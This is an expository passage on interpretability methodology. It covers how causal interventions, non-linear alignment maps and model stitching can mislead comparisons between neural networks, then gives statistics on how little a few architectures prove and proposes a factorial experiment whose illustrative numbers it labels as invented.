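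Stricter tests can rule out some competing explanations of a network's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a network in which nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the output changes to 1, which a circuit containing only A does not predict. Setting A to 1 rules out B alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes passes. For groups of neurons, this means testing the members separately as well as together.

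### How much freedom does the comparison have?

To show that two networks use the same algorithm, researchers usually look for the algorithm's intermediate values in each. For example, the right way to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". One algorithm first works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then chooses the other name. To test for this intermediate value, a researcher replaces the part of the activations that supposedly carries it with the same part from another example. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change accordingly.

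An alignment map converts activations into new coordinates so that the researcher can identify which part to replace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) varied how complex this map could be. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. None of these models can do the task with random weights, and the two smallest cannot do it even after training.

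This is possible because almost every sentence leaves a slightly different pattern of activations, even in a random network. A flexible map can identify each pattern and replace it with one that produces the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that some map of this kind exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can produce every output. But the proof does not guarantee that training will find the map. In a smaller experiment, no map tested raised accuracy much above 50 per cent for one of the three algorithms.

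Linear maps were more informative, because in the 410-million-parameter Pythia they came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task. Linear maps would, however, miss a value that the network represents non-linearly. Small recurrent networks sometimes represent values this way, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model doing so for a value with a causal role.

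Two networks can perform well when joined by a linear map even if they don't represent similar information. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable linear layer. Researchers often conclude that the two networks represent similar information if the combination performs as well as the receiver did alone. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a sender trained only on patches of colour to a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and taught the linear layer to assign one digit to each colour. The combination was right 100 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the digit network on its own task.

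Larger networks gave similar results. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched before the first block | Stitched before the final layer | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | Birdsong classifier | 15.4 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random vectors in clusters | Photograph classifier | 4.8 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Classifier trained without useful texture | Photograph classifier | 10.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

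Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds when the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, because the linear layer then only has to map each cluster to one of the receiver's classes, whatever the cluster represents. They stitched only networks of identical design, but their explanation doesn't depend on the designs matching. If they are right, successful stitching doesn't show that two networks represent the same things. Failure is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a linear layer that would work.

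A reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), criticizes the standard procedure for ignoring invariances, the changes in the input that leave a network's output unaffected. For example, changing the digit affects a digit classifier's output but not a colour classifier's. The paper adds that training the stitch to match outputs can be too lenient, while matching activations directly can be too strict because later layers may ignore some differences. It proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the receiver's activations in every layer from the stitch to the second-to-last layer.

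A match between groups should therefore hold on inputs not used to fit it, under the same map for every pair of networks. The same procedure should fail to find a match in an untrained network.

### How much do three architectures prove?

Suppose that a study avoids all these problems and finds an effect in every architecture it tests. How common could architectures without the effect still be? Let q be the share of all architectures that lack it. One randomly chosen architecture shows the effect with probability 1 − q, and three independently chosen ones all show it with probability (1 − q)³. At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only those values of q that would make it less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains possible satisfies:

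(1 − q)³ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

So up to 63 per cent of architectures could lack the effect. With two architectures, the exponent is 1/2 and the limit is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, or 78 per cent. The limit falls slowly as the number of architectures grows:

| Architectures tested, all with the effect | Share that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
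| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three successes cannot rule out that 63 per cent of architectures lack the effect, but they don't make that figure probable. More seeds don't help, because ten training runs of one architecture show that the effect is reliable in that architecture but still count as one success.

Real studies can't support even the claims these limits allow, because nobody chooses architectures at random. Researchers have no agreed list to draw from, so they choose models that are available and familiar. Heap and colleagues, for example, chose Pythia because interpretability researchers already use it widely. Popular models also share designs. LLaMA and Mistral are so alike that the four networks in the coalition study are closer to three independent cases.

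Researchers can also support a general claim by comparing networks chosen to test a suspected cause. If they suspect that an effect depends on attention, a pair of networks that differ only in attention is more informative than ten popular transformers. A single clear exception would also refute the claim that every architecture has the effect. Researchers running a small study should therefore choose architectures that differ in the suspected causes and limit their conclusions to those causes.

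### A design that could decide the matter

The following experiment would do this for groups of neurons. It trains every combination of the settings below.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| MLP | Gated; plain |
| How tokens exchange information | Attention; a state-space layer |
| Tuning of the MLPs | Rank-8 adapters; full-rank changes |
| Task | Modular addition; ranking passages by relevance |
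| Seed | Five per combination |

This design requires 20 small language models, pretrained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and 80 tuned versions. Mamba itself has almost no counterpart to MLP neurons, so every block would contain an attention or state-space layer followed by a separate MLP. Both tuning methods would change only the MLPs, so that they differ in rank but not in which parts of the network can learn. Gated and plain MLPs cannot match in both neuron count and parameter count, so the main experiment would match neurons and a smaller one would match parameters.

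A unit would always be one hidden channel of an MLP, not a coordinate of the residual stream. Ablation would always replace a channel's activation with its average on the task. The researchers would form groups with OCA and grade them by ablation on new inputs, so that they don't grade groups with the same score they used to select them. The baselines would be groups of the same size, formed at random, by clustering, or from neurons that push the output in the same direction. The researchers would also ablate each member of a group alone.

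Comparing effects across models requires a common scale. Suppose that guessing gives an error of 0.25, and ablating a group raises one model's error from 0.05 to 0.10 and another's from 0.15 to 0.20. Both errors rise by 0.05, but the first model loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing (0.05 / 0.20) and the second loses half (0.05 / 0.10). An untrained network has no such advantage, so to compare trained and untrained networks, researchers would instead measure how much ablation changes each network's output relative to the output's normal variation.

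Each of the six claims would then require a different result:

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The method runs | It returns several groups in all four architectures, with the same definition of a neuron |
| 2. The groups beat baselines | They do more damage than every baseline in all four, and this lead disappears in untrained networks |
| 3. The groups have similar statistics | Sizes and effects vary no more between architectures than between seeds, and differ from those in untrained networks |
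| 4. Groups with the same function exist | For most groups in one architecture, ablating some group in another harms the same inputs, about as often as between two seeds |
| 5. The groups match one to one | A matching based on half the inputs also holds on the other half, about as well between architectures as between seeds |
| 6. The groups carry out the same algorithm | Swapping intermediate values through a linear map changes the answers as that algorithm predicts, but not as its rivals predict, and fails in untrained networks |

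Modular addition is the better task for testing claim 6 because researchers already know different algorithms that solve it, such as the clock and the pizza. Testing on relevance ranking would show whether the other results extend to a task with no known solution.

Several of these results depend on comparing the differences between architectures with the differences between random seeds. The invented numbers below illustrate this comparison for claim 3. Each is the average share of performance lost when researchers ablate one of the method's groups, minus the share lost when they ablate a random group, in percentage points. All are for one task and one tuning method.

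| Architecture | Five seeds | Mean | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, attention | 24, 19, 22, 27, 18 | 22 | 13.5 |
| Plain, attention | 21, 25, 17, 20, 22 | 21 | 8.5 |
| Gated, no attention | 12, 15, 9, 11, 13 | 12 | 5.0 |
| Plain, no attention | 10, 16, 13, 8, 8 | 11 | 12.0 |

The average variance between seeds is 9.75. A mean of five seeds varies less than a single run, so if architecture had no effect, the variance of the four means should be about 9.75 / 5 = 1.95. It is 33.7, about 17 times as much, so architecture clearly matters.

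The design also separates the effects of attention and gating. The networks with attention average 21.5 and those without it 11.5, a difference of 10 points. The gated networks average 17 and the plain ones 16, a difference of 1 point. Seed variation alone would typically shift either difference by about 1.4 points, so attention has a large effect and gating has no detectable one. The groups still beat random ones in all 20 runs, so on these numbers they pass the random-baseline part of claim 2 in every architecture, but claim 3 fails for the size of their effects.

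If the two architectures without attention had averaged 20 and 23 instead, the variance of the four means would be 1.7. That is no more than variation between seeds would produce, so the result would fit claim 3. The architectures could still differ by one or two points, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference that small.

Claims 4 and 5 need the same comparison for pairs of networks. Suppose that 60 per cent of groups have a partner in a network of the same architecture trained from another seed, 54 per cent have one in a different architecture, and 10 per cent have one in an untrained network. The matching procedure therefore produces 10 per cent without any learning. Subtracting this leaves 50 points between seeds and 44 between architectures, so 88 per cent of the repeatable agreement remains when the architecture changes. If a study reported only the 54 per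 cent, the result would look like a failure to match almost half the groups, although 40 per cent have no partner even between seeds of the same architecture.
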